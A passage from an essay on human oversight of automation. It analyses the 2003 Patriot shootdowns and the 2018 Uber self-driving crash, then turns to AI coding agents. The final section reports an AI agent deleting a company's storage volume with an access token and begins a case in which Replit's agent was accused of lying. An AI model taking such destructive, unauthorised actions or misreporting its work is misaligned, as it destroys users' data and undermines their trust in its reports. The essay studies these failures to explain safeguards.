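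US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British Board did not dispute that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed those rules among the contributory factors.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a second look before Patriot fired again. Hawley writes that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. A battery could still track and classify targets at full speed, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

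| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No shot | No shot until an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No shot | Engages a target classified as hostile unless an operator halts it |

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a bombing raid near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings on the events before the missile launch. The last two steps below come from Hawley and from *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for a Dallas television station.

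1. A Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command centre.
2. The command centre also designated the aircraft's path as that of a missile.
3. Seconds later, a second battery, nearer the front, detected the same supposed missile and concluded that it was the target.
4. An officer at the command centre, the tactical director, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
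5. The second battery was in automatic mode, so its return to ready set off the launch of two missiles.

White was killed. The crew's screens showed that they had destroyed a ballistic missile, and they celebrated.

Hawley says that the tactical director only wanted the launchers prepared, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. According to Central Command's summary, as the Post reported it, the command centre ordered the launch. The two versions are compatible, because the order led to a launch whatever the director meant. But they imply different failures, since in Hawley's version nobody made the final decision to fire, while in Central Command's somebody made it and was wrong.

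Accounts also disagree about what the radar had detected. In 2007 Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which agrees with Central Command. By 2017 he was describing a false track with no missile behind it. In that version, the interceptor's seeker looked for a missile near the end of its flight, found none, and homed in on the F/A-18 because it happened to be there. Hawley had worked on the Army's study of the shootdowns, so his later account deserves weight, but it is hard to test. Riggs found that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so the Army, unlike the Vincennes investigators, had no tapes to check against the crew's memories.

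### Why the second look failed

The new procedure kept the launchers on standby, but it did not require anyone to examine the target before taking them off standby. An officer could therefore follow the procedure without learning anything new about the object on the screen.

The tactical director understood "ready" as a state of preparation, but it was also the last condition a battery in automatic mode needed to fire. Commanders had tried to add a consent step to a system that fired unless someone vetoed it, but they had tied that consent to a routine order that someone might give for another reason. Once the director gave the order, the system would again fire by default, and anyone who objected had only seconds to stop it.

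Riggs describes a useful check on the operator's console, a tab that showed whether a target was flying at the speed of a missile or the slower speed of an aircraft. The interceptors launched before anyone could consult it.

Central Command found that matching reports made the soldiers "increasingly confident" that they were all tracking the same hostile missile. Such agreement is strong evidence only if the observers make their mistakes independently. These batteries used the same type of radar and software, which had been producing false missile tracks for weeks, and the command centre was working from their reports. A pilot or a different type of radar could have provided much stronger evidence, but the Defense Science Board found that the links and software for combining data from different systems were "simply not there", and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

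In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have readied the launchers, but an operator would have had to authorise the shot. That step might have left time to check the target's speed. The operator might also have approved the shot quickly, because the symbol looked unlike the earlier false tracks and the computer predicted an impact on the operators' own position.

White's wingman survived a similar error. According to Riggs's sources, a Patriot battery about 100 miles further south saw the wingman's F/A-18 reclassified from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but it was further from the supposed threat, so its officers had more time to examine the flight data, and they did not fire. Riggs had left the unit by then and relies on unnamed soldiers, but his account suggests that people using the same equipment could detect this error if they had time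 to check before the missiles launched.

### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30-day campaign. Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 flights. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot fire units had observed every flight once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, with one fatal error in every 1.2 million, a rate few machines or people match at any task.

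But American Patriot units fired at only 11 targets, nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their engagements were fratricides. Both figures are correct. They differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered the missiles that Patriot engaged by more than 4,000 to one.

The expected share of engagements that are fratricides is

F × e ÷ (F × e + M × d),

where F is the number of friendly flights, e is the chance that Patriot wrongly engages one of them, M is the number of enemy missiles that it should engage, and d is the share of those that it does engage. With 41,000 flights, an error rate of one in 20,500, and nine missiles all engaged, this gives 2 ÷ (2 + 9), or 18 per cent. The other rows below are hypothetical.

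| Friendly flights | Wrong engagements | Missiles engaged | Fratricides as share of engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 flights | 9 | 18% |
| 41,000 | 1 in 205,000 flights | 9 | 2% |
| 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 flights | 900 | 0.2% |

Making the system ten times more accurate would have cut the share of wrong shots to 2 per cent. Facing a hundred times as many missiles would have cut it to 0.2 per cent, but Patriot would still have shot down both friendly aircraft. The percentage therefore depends as much on the number of enemy missiles as on Patriot's accuracy. An automatic mode designed for a heavy missile attack will have a much worse ratio of wrong shots to right ones in a war with few enemy missiles and many friendly jets.

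Two shootdowns are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of two is about 0.24 to 7.2, or between one shootdown per 170,000 flights and one per 5,700. The average also doesn't account for large differences in exposure, since some flights passed much closer to Patriot batteries than others.

More importantly, one in 20,500 is the error rate of the machines and their crews together. The software alone did far worse. Riggs reports that hundreds of false missile tracks appeared during the war, and crews fired on hardly any of them. There were far fewer real missiles. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a Central Command spokesperson as saying that Patriot destroyed nine and did not engage six more because of where they were going to land. If "hundreds" means as few as 200, about 93 per cent of the missile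 tracks were false. This figure is rough, since several radars may have tracked the same real missile, and false tracks sometimes came in groups. But a crew who knew it would have had good reason to double-check any missile symbol.

Most Patriot crews did not know about the false tracks. According to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, a battery in Jordan had seen them before the invasion, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. There, the trainer from the contractor, Raytheon, could not reproduce the false tracks for crews to practise on. Before the war, Riggs was in a battalion operations centre when a Raytheon employee burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

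Aircrews also came to fear the batteries. On 25 March an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, destroying the radar but injuring nobody. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system. An F-16 pilot quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* complained that Patriots were "locking us up on a regular basis".

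The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4 IFF, which had also performed poorly in training exercises. This would reduce the chance of error on each flight. The Board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would reduce the number of flights at risk, and more operator control, which would help operators catch the remaining errors.

### The case for the automatic mode

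The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". It judged eight of the nine missile engagements to be successes and the ninth a probable success, and no missile that Patriot engaged caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The targets were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, but their short range left crews little time.

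The stronger argument for automatic firing concerns a kind of attack that never came. Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy* argues that Patriot and Aegis have fully automatic modes because a salvo of missiles can exceed people's capacity to respond. Bertuccelli's slides allow a rough check. They put the time to verify and identify a target at 10 to 60 seconds, and the flight time of an Iraqi Al Samoud missile at three to four minutes. At 30 seconds each, a crew would need three minutes to identify six missiles, which is most or all of the missiles' flight time. The crew would also need time to detect the missiles and prepare the launchers, and the interceptors would need time to reach their targets. Requiring consent for each shot would therefore let some of the missiles through.

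Hawley accepts this argument, despite his criticism of Patriot. He warns that operators can also trust automation too little and intervene so often that it cannot deal with a mass attack.

Bertuccelli also argues that failing to fire at a real missile could kill thousands of people, while firing at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If a missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill two, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that the missile is real exceeds about one in 500. By that standard, crews should have fired even if more than nine in ten symbols were false.

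This calculation includes only two choices, firing or not firing, but crews often could spend a few seconds checking the target's speed and then fire if it was a missile. The southern battery did this and lost nothing. The calculation justifies an immediate shot only when a check would use up the last chance to intercept. It also assumes that each missed missile would cause enormous losses. That was a natural fear when intelligence officers were predicting chemical attacks around Karbala, but it was not based on measurement.

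The possibility of a mass attack justifies having an automatic mode available, but not leaving it on for a month in which only nine missiles needed to be shot down. The Defense Science Board similarly criticized Patriot's largely automatic protocol as a poor match for the conditions of the war. However, commanders could not have known beforehand that Iraq would fire so few missiles.

After White's death, commanders went to the opposite extreme. According to Trench Art, they barred crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic modes. Hawley describes a more drastic change: the Air Force removed Patriot units' authority to engage anything, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Against a ballistic missile that approval would often come too late, so he believes the rule took Patriot "out of the fight". The rule certainly reduced the risk to friendly aircraft, as switching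 off the batteries would have, but Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to engage, so nobody learned how much it would have weakened missile defence.

### Crews who agree with the machine

Hawley's claim that a badly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice applies to both consent and veto modes. A crew that approves every target the software proposes only delays the shot, and a crew that never uses its veto has no effect on whether the battery fires.

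Much of the evidence about training supports him. In Hawley's 2007 account, Patriot's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question", even though operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified targets. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions in the control vans and battalion command centres. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" to leave to "crews trained to such a limited standard".

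But the claim does not hold for every crew in 2003. The southern battery held its fire despite an order to launch. The day after White's death, according to Riggs, the screens of the battery that had shot him down showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

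These soldiers had presumably had much the same training as the others, and those in the second case had just learned about the system's errors through harsh experience. This fits Hawley's view that crews must learn from experience when to trust a system and when to look more closely. It also suggests that telling crews how often their screens had been wrong might have helped before anyone had time to redesign their training. Knowing about the errors would not have been enough, though, because a sceptical operator in the battery that killed White would still have needed to check the target before the launchers became ready.

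The crews' trust in the system was not entirely their own doing. Ding traces the Patriot accidents, among others, to software decisions made long before the battle. Patriot's automatic mode had come from Safeguard decades earlier. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptors after launch. Hawley considered this unfair, and Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

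### Changes since 2003

The Army's first large remedy was to move the firing decision to the battalion command post. Hawley's 2007 report describes a new fire coordination centre there, based on the idea that two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone. He compares it to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because a full room of people on the Vincennes passed a false report to the captain. Still, the new centre promised Patriot crews more information than the crew that shot down the Tornado had.

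The Army tested the centre in 2006, together with new software intended to correct many of the faults of 2003. Fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley, whose team took part, thought the results were hard to interpret because the soldiers had been poorly prepared.

By 2017 Hawley reported some progress. The Army had accepted that the system was sometimes wrong and had added further oversight of firing decisions. Trainees practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the computer's classification of a target. But training was not much longer, soldiers still moved on before they were truly proficient, and the same sorts of error still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. The Air Force still held the authority to approve any Patriot shot.

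Friendly-fire losses continued in 2026, during the war with Iran, but the reports of them do not identify Patriot as the cause. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March. US Central Command attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, according to Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspected that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. On 4 December another American aircraft shot down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, according to preliminary findings reported by Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. All seven aviators aboard the four aircraft survived.

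## Watching a machine that rarely fails: the Uber crash of 2018

The Patriot crew who shot down Nathan White had false information about what was in the sky and only seconds to question it. The safety driver in Uber's test car had a clear view of the road, working brakes and steering, and probably enough time to use them. But she spent five of the last six seconds before the crash looking down towards where she had put her phone.

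People who watch automated systems can lose attention in two ways. Their vigilance can decline, so the longer they watch for a rare event, the more likely they are to miss it. They can also develop automation complacency, monitoring a system less because it has been reliable so far. A rest break may restore vigilance, but it won't reduce complacency, because the supervisor still trusts the system as much as before.

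Calling someone complacent requires a standard for how closely they should have been watching. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a scale for measuring the tendency, finds that existing definitions broadly agree that complacency occurs when someone monitoring an automated system checks it less often than they should and performs worse as a result. Uber's standard was strict, according to the *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents. Operators had to hover over the steering wheel and brake pedal, ready to take over at any moment, and could not use a hand-held phone.

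### The last six seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. She wore a dark coat, her bicycle had no side reflectors, and she had enough methamphetamine in her blood to impair her judgement. The test car, a Volvo XC90, was approaching at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. Uber's software did all the driving on pre-mapped routes, using radar, cameras and a laser scanner called lidar. The operator was "on the loop", meaning that the car drove itself unless she intervened.

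The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which combines the car's records with video of the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label and predicted path for Herzberg | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | Not yet detected | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | "Vehicle", no predicted path | Radar detects her, 107 m ahead |
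| 5.2 | 44.6 | "Other", stationary | Lidar detects her |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | "Vehicle", stationary | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | "Vehicle", driving along the next lane | Car comes out of a curve, 74 m away |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | "Bicycle", stationary | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | "Bicycle", riding along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | "Other", stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer round her |
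| 1.2 | 43.2 | "Bicycle", in the car's path | Steering plan no longer works; braking suppressed |
| 1 | | | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | "Bicycle", in the car's path | Suppression ends; alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the wheel |

The sensors tracked Herzberg until the impact, but the software never predicted that she would walk across the road. It normally predicted an object's path from its past positions and a "goal" that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever Herzberg's label changed, the software discarded her past positions, which would have shown her moving steadily sideways towards the car's lane. Without them, it could only predict that she would stay still or travel along her current lane.

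Correctly labelling the victim a pedestrian might not have been enough either. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only by continuously labelling someone a pedestrian and measuring their movement. Yet Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks and trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, whom the operators told investigators they routinely encountered. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

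The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and began a procedure that Uber called "action suppression". For one second, it held back the planned braking while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator got no warning until an alarm sounded at the end of that second, 0.2 seconds before impact.

The operator turned the wheel 0.18 seconds after the alarm, too soon to have been reacting to it. She was more likely reacting to what she saw when she looked up. She first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

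### How much road the car needed

Uber's software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 70 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity. It also limited jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 m/s³. A low jerk limit makes the ride smoother but delays full braking.

At 3.9 seconds before impact the car was travelling at 44.8 mph, or 20 m/s. If the brakes could reach 7 m/s² instantly, the stopping distance would be

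v² ÷ 2a = 20² ÷ (2 × 7) = 28.6 m.

With the jerk limit, the calculation has two stages. The brakes take 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full force. During that time the car slows by ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s and covers

20 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³ ÷ 6) = 25.7 m.

The car is then travelling at 15.1 m/s and needs another 15.1² ÷ 14 = 16.3 m to stop, for a total of 42 m. The jerk limit increases the stopping distance by almost half.

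The next table compares these figures with full braking by a person, which police measured at 0.92 g (9 m/s²) in tests on that road. The last column is calculated from the car's position 74 metres away, 3.9 seconds before impact, assuming the car kept a steady speed until it braked.

| Braking | Stopping distance | Latest start, in seconds before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking by a person, 9 m/s² | 22 m | 1.3 |
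| Software, 7 m/s² reached instantly | 29 m | 1.6 |
| Software, 7 m/s² with the jerk limit | 42 m | 2.3 |

The car had to start braking about 2.3 seconds before impact to stop within its own limits. The software had been tracking Herzberg for over three seconds by then, but it recognised the emergency more than a second too late because it had discarded her earlier positions.

Removing the one-second suppression would not have prevented the crash by itself. Herzberg was about 22 metres away when the suppression began. If the car had started braking then, within its deceleration and jerk limits, it would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. If the jerk limit had also been removed, the impact speed would have been about 18 mph, which is much more survivable. These rough estimates don't account for the chance that a slower car would have given her time to step clear.

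The emergency procedure described in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* also had a logical flaw. The software defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required more braking, or more jerk, than its limits allowed. After the one-second wait, it braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded the alarm and slowed the car gradually. But if the limits were too low to prevent a collision at the start of the second, they would be even less adequate at the end, when the car was some 20 metres closer. The car could therefore brake hard only if the danger had eased in the meantime, for example because the person had moved or the first reading was wrong.

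### How much time the operator had

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or at least reduce its force. It estimated that the operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, depending on when a careful driver would have seen her. When the system first detected her, the car was still on a curve, where drivers tend to watch their own lane. Once the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact, she was in the area a driver would normally scan.

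The NTSB calculated that a driver had to begin full braking within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, to stop in time. These figures look cautious because they are close to the time to impact minus the 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop. A braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at a steady speed, so the driver could have started braking later. Working from distances instead gives about 2.6 seconds from the start of the straight and 4.2 from first detection. American road designers commonly allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to notice a hazard and begin braking. A slow but attentive driver who took that long from the start of the straight would have stopped just in time according to the distance calculation, but would have hit Herzberg at a reduced speed according to the NTSB's.

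All this assumes that she was visible. The clear line of sight and working streetlights suggest that she was, which supports the NTSB's finding. In the dashboard video, she emerges from the dark only about two seconds before impact, which would have left even an attentive driver almost no time to react, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found it much brighter than it looks in the video. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. That distance is too generous for an ordinary driver, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test is weaker evidence than the line of sight and streetlights.

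An earlier alert could have helped even an inattentive operator. On the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, a sound warned her that the software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The table uses three seconds as a rough estimate of her response time to alerts at different moments, and assumes she then brakes fully.

| Alert | Time left to begin full braking | Result with a three-second response |
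|---|---|---|
| At first detection, 5.6 s before impact | 4.2 s | Stops about 25 m short of Herzberg |
| At the third label, 4.2 s before impact | 2.9 s | Hits her at about 14 mph |
| At the start of suppression, 1.2 s before impact | None | Hits her before braking begins |
| At the actual alarm, 0.2 s before impact | None | Hits her before braking begins |

The first row shows how much time was available, but an alarm at that point would have been impractical. At 5.6 seconds the software had only detected something outside the car's path, and an alarm for every such object would sound almost constantly in city traffic. A better trigger might have been an object in the road whose label kept changing, a sign that the software was failing to classify it. By 4.2 seconds the software had already labelled Herzberg a "vehicle", then an "other", then a "vehicle" again. Nobody has published how often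 it relabelled harmless objects, so the number of false alarms this trigger would have caused is unknown.

### Why so much depended on the operator

Uber suppressed braking because it was worried about false alarms. Its unfinished software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and braking hard for each one would have caused violent, unnecessary manoeuvres and could have led other vehicles to hit the car from behind. Other vehicles had already rear-ended Uber's self-driving cars in 25 of the fleet's 37 crashes and incidents over the previous 18 months.

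A person can often tell a real hazard from a false one, so Uber made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency. She was supposed to take over if a collision was imminent and do nothing if the software had made a mistake. But the car gave no alert during the suppression, so she could not respond to the software's detection of a hazard. She had to notice the hazard herself, early enough to stop, so the arrangement worked only if she was watching all the time.

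Other safeguards could have compensated for a lapse, but Uber had removed two of them. One was Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which came standard on the car but was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

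Volvo simulated the crash with its own warning and braking systems switched on, varying Herzberg's speed and angle of crossing in 20 ways. The driver would have received a warning 2.5 seconds before impact, and the car would have started braking automatically 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its model assumed perfect sensors. The system was meant to handle pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, about the speed of the car at the time. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the Volvo either avoided it or slowed significantly.

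Volvo's warning would have left the operator only about 1.2 seconds to begin braking. That might have been enough for someone with a foot already over the pedal, but not for someone who needed three seconds. In most of Volvo's variations, automatic braking alone prevented the collision.

The other missing safeguard was a second operator. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. Uber then made logging easier with a tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB pointed out that the second operator could also have spotted hazards and reminded the driver of her duties. A driver would be very unlikely to stream a television programme for 39 minutes beside a colleague, though a colleague busy with a laptop might have missed Herzberg too.

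Uber also had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. They knew phones were a problem, since Uber had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and had retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had recently won a performance award.

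### Why people stop watching

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had told investigators that she was attending to the tablet, but its records contain no interaction near the time of the crash. She spent 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, during the first lap of the route, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened.

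The classic experiment on vigilance came out of a similar problem in the Second World War, when British radar operators on long patrols were missing submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps, one each second. Twelve times in each half-hour, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the volunteers had to press a key. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second. After that, their performance became only slightly worse.

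Later research has mostly found the same. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots and other operators, reports several studies in which people could not sustain efficient attention for hours. In driving simulators, people who supervised a partly automated car for 40 minutes also spotted fewer hazards as time went on.

Declining vigilance does not explain the Tempe crash very well. The operator's phone began streaming a programme at 9:16 p.m., before the car had reached a public road, and her longest look down came only about a quarter of an hour into the drive. She had chosen a distraction before she started watching the road, rather than gradually tiring of the task.

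Complacency fits better. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how it affects performance. Volunteers in a simple flight simulator steered, managed fuel and supervised an automated system meant to detect and correct engine faults. For some, the system caught a constant share of the faults, either 87.5 per cent or 56.25 per cent. For others, it switched between these rates every ten minutes. Volunteers with the changing system noticed 82 per cent of the faults it missed, while those with the constant system noticed only 33 per cent.

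People monitored the steady system poorly even when it missed almost half of the faults, so high reliability was not the only cause. Its consistency seems to have led them to stop checking. Other research has found that people catch more failures when automation is less reliable, but still fewer than when they do the task by hand.

In a second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers do nothing but monitor the automation. The volunteers detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. This complicates the case against Uber's design, because an Uber operator's main task was monitoring the road, with only occasional logging. The result suggests that the job as Uber defined it might have been manageable, at least for a short time. The operator changed the job by adding a more interesting second task. But the laboratory sessions were short and full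 of faults, whereas a test driver could spend a whole shift without meeting a dangerous one. People with nothing else to do for that long tend to find something, so designers should expect operators to add a task.

The kind of failure operators were used to may also have mattered. The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. When the software disengaged, it sounded an alert, as it had earlier that evening. An operator could reasonably conclude that the car would alert her whenever she needed to take over. But as the car approached Herzberg, the software failed without alerting her until it was too late. Nobody can show that she had come to rely on the alerts, and the NTSB's diagnosis of complacency is similarly hard to prove, because she may have been someone who also used her phone while driving ordinary cars. Her driving record listed four traffic violations in ten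 years, none of them for using a phone, but that doesn't show how attentive she usually was at the wheel.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper on industrial control rooms and aircraft.

1. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable.
2. They cannot automate everything, so they leave a person to handle whatever the machine cannot.
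3. That person must now watch for rare failures, which people do badly. Drawing on Mackworth, Bainbridge thought that even a highly motivated person could not pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happened.
4. The person must also take over when the machine fails, usually in unusual conditions. But they have had little practice at the task and may not know what has just been happening.

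Better automation makes this problem worse, because failures become rarer and the operator gets even less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training.

Uber's design closely matches the second and third steps. The software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross between crosswalks, so a person had to watch for such crossings hour after hour. The fourth step matters less here, because braking for someone in the road takes no rare skill and the operator still knew how to do it. She was looking at her phone, so more training in emergency manoeuvres would not have helped.

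A reasonable reply to Bainbridge is that automation can still be worth having if it prevents more accidents than inattentive supervisors cause, as it almost certainly has in aviation. But this defence holds only if the machine can usually compensate for its supervisor's lapses. Uber was using operators because it did not yet know whether its software was good enough, so it could not rely on the software to do this.

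### How far cameras and alerts help

Carmakers now commonly use a camera to track the driver's eyes and sound an alarm when the driver looks away for too long. Uber installed such a system after the crash. If the driver looked away for several seconds, it chimed and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. This fixed the main weakness of the old camera, whose footage was rarely reviewed.

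Older systems monitored the driver's hands instead of eyes, by measuring small forces on the steering wheel. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that drivers can defeat these systems by hanging an object on the wheel. Camera systems are harder to defeat, but two fatal crashes in 2024 showed that they can still classify a distracted driver as attentive. Both involved Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on certain motorways while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel.

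The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains how the camera failed. BlueCruise gave its first alert when a driver had looked away from the road for more than five continuous seconds, but any forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer. In San Antonio, Texas, a driver hit a stationary car at about 75 mph, killing the other driver. In the five seconds before the crash, he looked mostly at the central screen, probably to follow directions to a charging station. He looked ahead three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The system rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

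In Philadelphia, a driver killed two people when she hit their stationary cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The camera could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. The camera's failure was only part of the cause, because the driver was also impaired by alcohol.

The NTSB asked Ford to count short distractions that add up over a longer period and to detect phones in the driver's line of sight. Both changes would help, but the driver would still have to look away for some time before an alarm of this kind could sound, and at 75 mph a car covers 167 metres in five seconds.

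In the Tempe crash, the operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. With Ford's five-second threshold, the alarm would have sounded just as she was looking up, too late for full braking to stop the car. A two-second threshold would have alerted her four seconds before impact and left her about 2.7 seconds to begin braking. She had needed slightly longer than that earlier in the evening. The alarm would also have sounded whenever a driver looked at a mirror or the tablet for more than two seconds, and people learn to ignore alarms that are usually unnecessary.

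Cameras probably do more good by changing drivers' habits than by rescuing a driver at the last moment. A five-second alarm would certainly have caught the operator's 26.5-second look, which came more than 23 minutes before the crash. A supervisor who received a report of it could have called her in. This only works if somebody has authority over the driver and reads the reports promptly. A test company can arrange that, but a private car owner has no supervisor.

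There is little evidence yet that partial automation makes ordinary driving safer, with or without better monitoring. The NTSB cites a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. The study found that cars with partial automation had no lower crash rate than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. It covered Nissans and BMWs from 2013 to 2019, so the result is weak evidence about the newest cameras.

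Drivers also cannot rely on automatic braking to make up for a lapse in attention. Ford designed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, because the company worried that it would brake for road signs and bridges. The separate emergency braking system required a high degree of certainty before braking, and it did not brake in either crash. Like Uber, Ford had reduced false alarms by leaving some of the most dangerous situations to a person who had little else to do.

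Lower speed avoids much of this trade-off. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and ended action suppression. It also raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and drove no faster than 25 mph, a speed at which it reported no increase in false alarms. If the software still braked at no more than 7 m/s², it could now stop the car in about 11 metres, half the car's distance from Herzberg when the old software detected the emergency.

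## Instructions and enforced limits: AI agents that deleted data

Uber's ban on hand-held phones was an instruction, so it depended on operators obeying it. A locked box for phones at the depot would have been an enforced limit, which doesn't depend on obedience. The same distinction applies to AI agents. Telling an agent not to delete a production database is an instruction, while giving it an account that can only read the database is an enforced limit.

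An instruction to an agent is just more text for the language model to read. It makes some outputs less likely, but nothing checks the agent's next command against it before the command runs. A reply in *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, a thread on the forum of the AI coding tool Cursor, recommends using both a rule telling the agent to ask before it deletes whole folders and an enforced limit called a "hook", a small program that checks each command and blocks any that match a list. The reply calls the hook "the most reliable guard".

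### How a coding agent gets its power

A language model only produces text. A coding agent adds a program that treats some of this text as shell commands, the typed orders that control a computer. The program runs each command and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next command. The agent often runs with the permissions of the person who started it, in which case it can delete any file that person could.

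Access tokens can let an agent act on other computers. A token is a string of characters that a program sends to an online service in place of a password. The service lets anyone who presents the token take the actions it permits. Developers often save tokens in files for their scripts, and an agent that can read those files can use the tokens too.

An AI agent deleted the data of PocketOS, a small software company, by sending a request to a cloud company's API (application programming interface), which accepts requests from programs. The request contained a token and the command "volumeDelete" with the ID of a storage volume. The cloud company's server checked the token and carried out the command. It did not check whether an AI agent had sent the request or whether anyone wanted the volume deleted.

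### The code freeze at Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app on Replit, an online platform whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language descriptions. Tom's Hardware reports that he still seemed positive at the end of the eighth day, although he had already accused the agent of lies or half-truths in an apology email.

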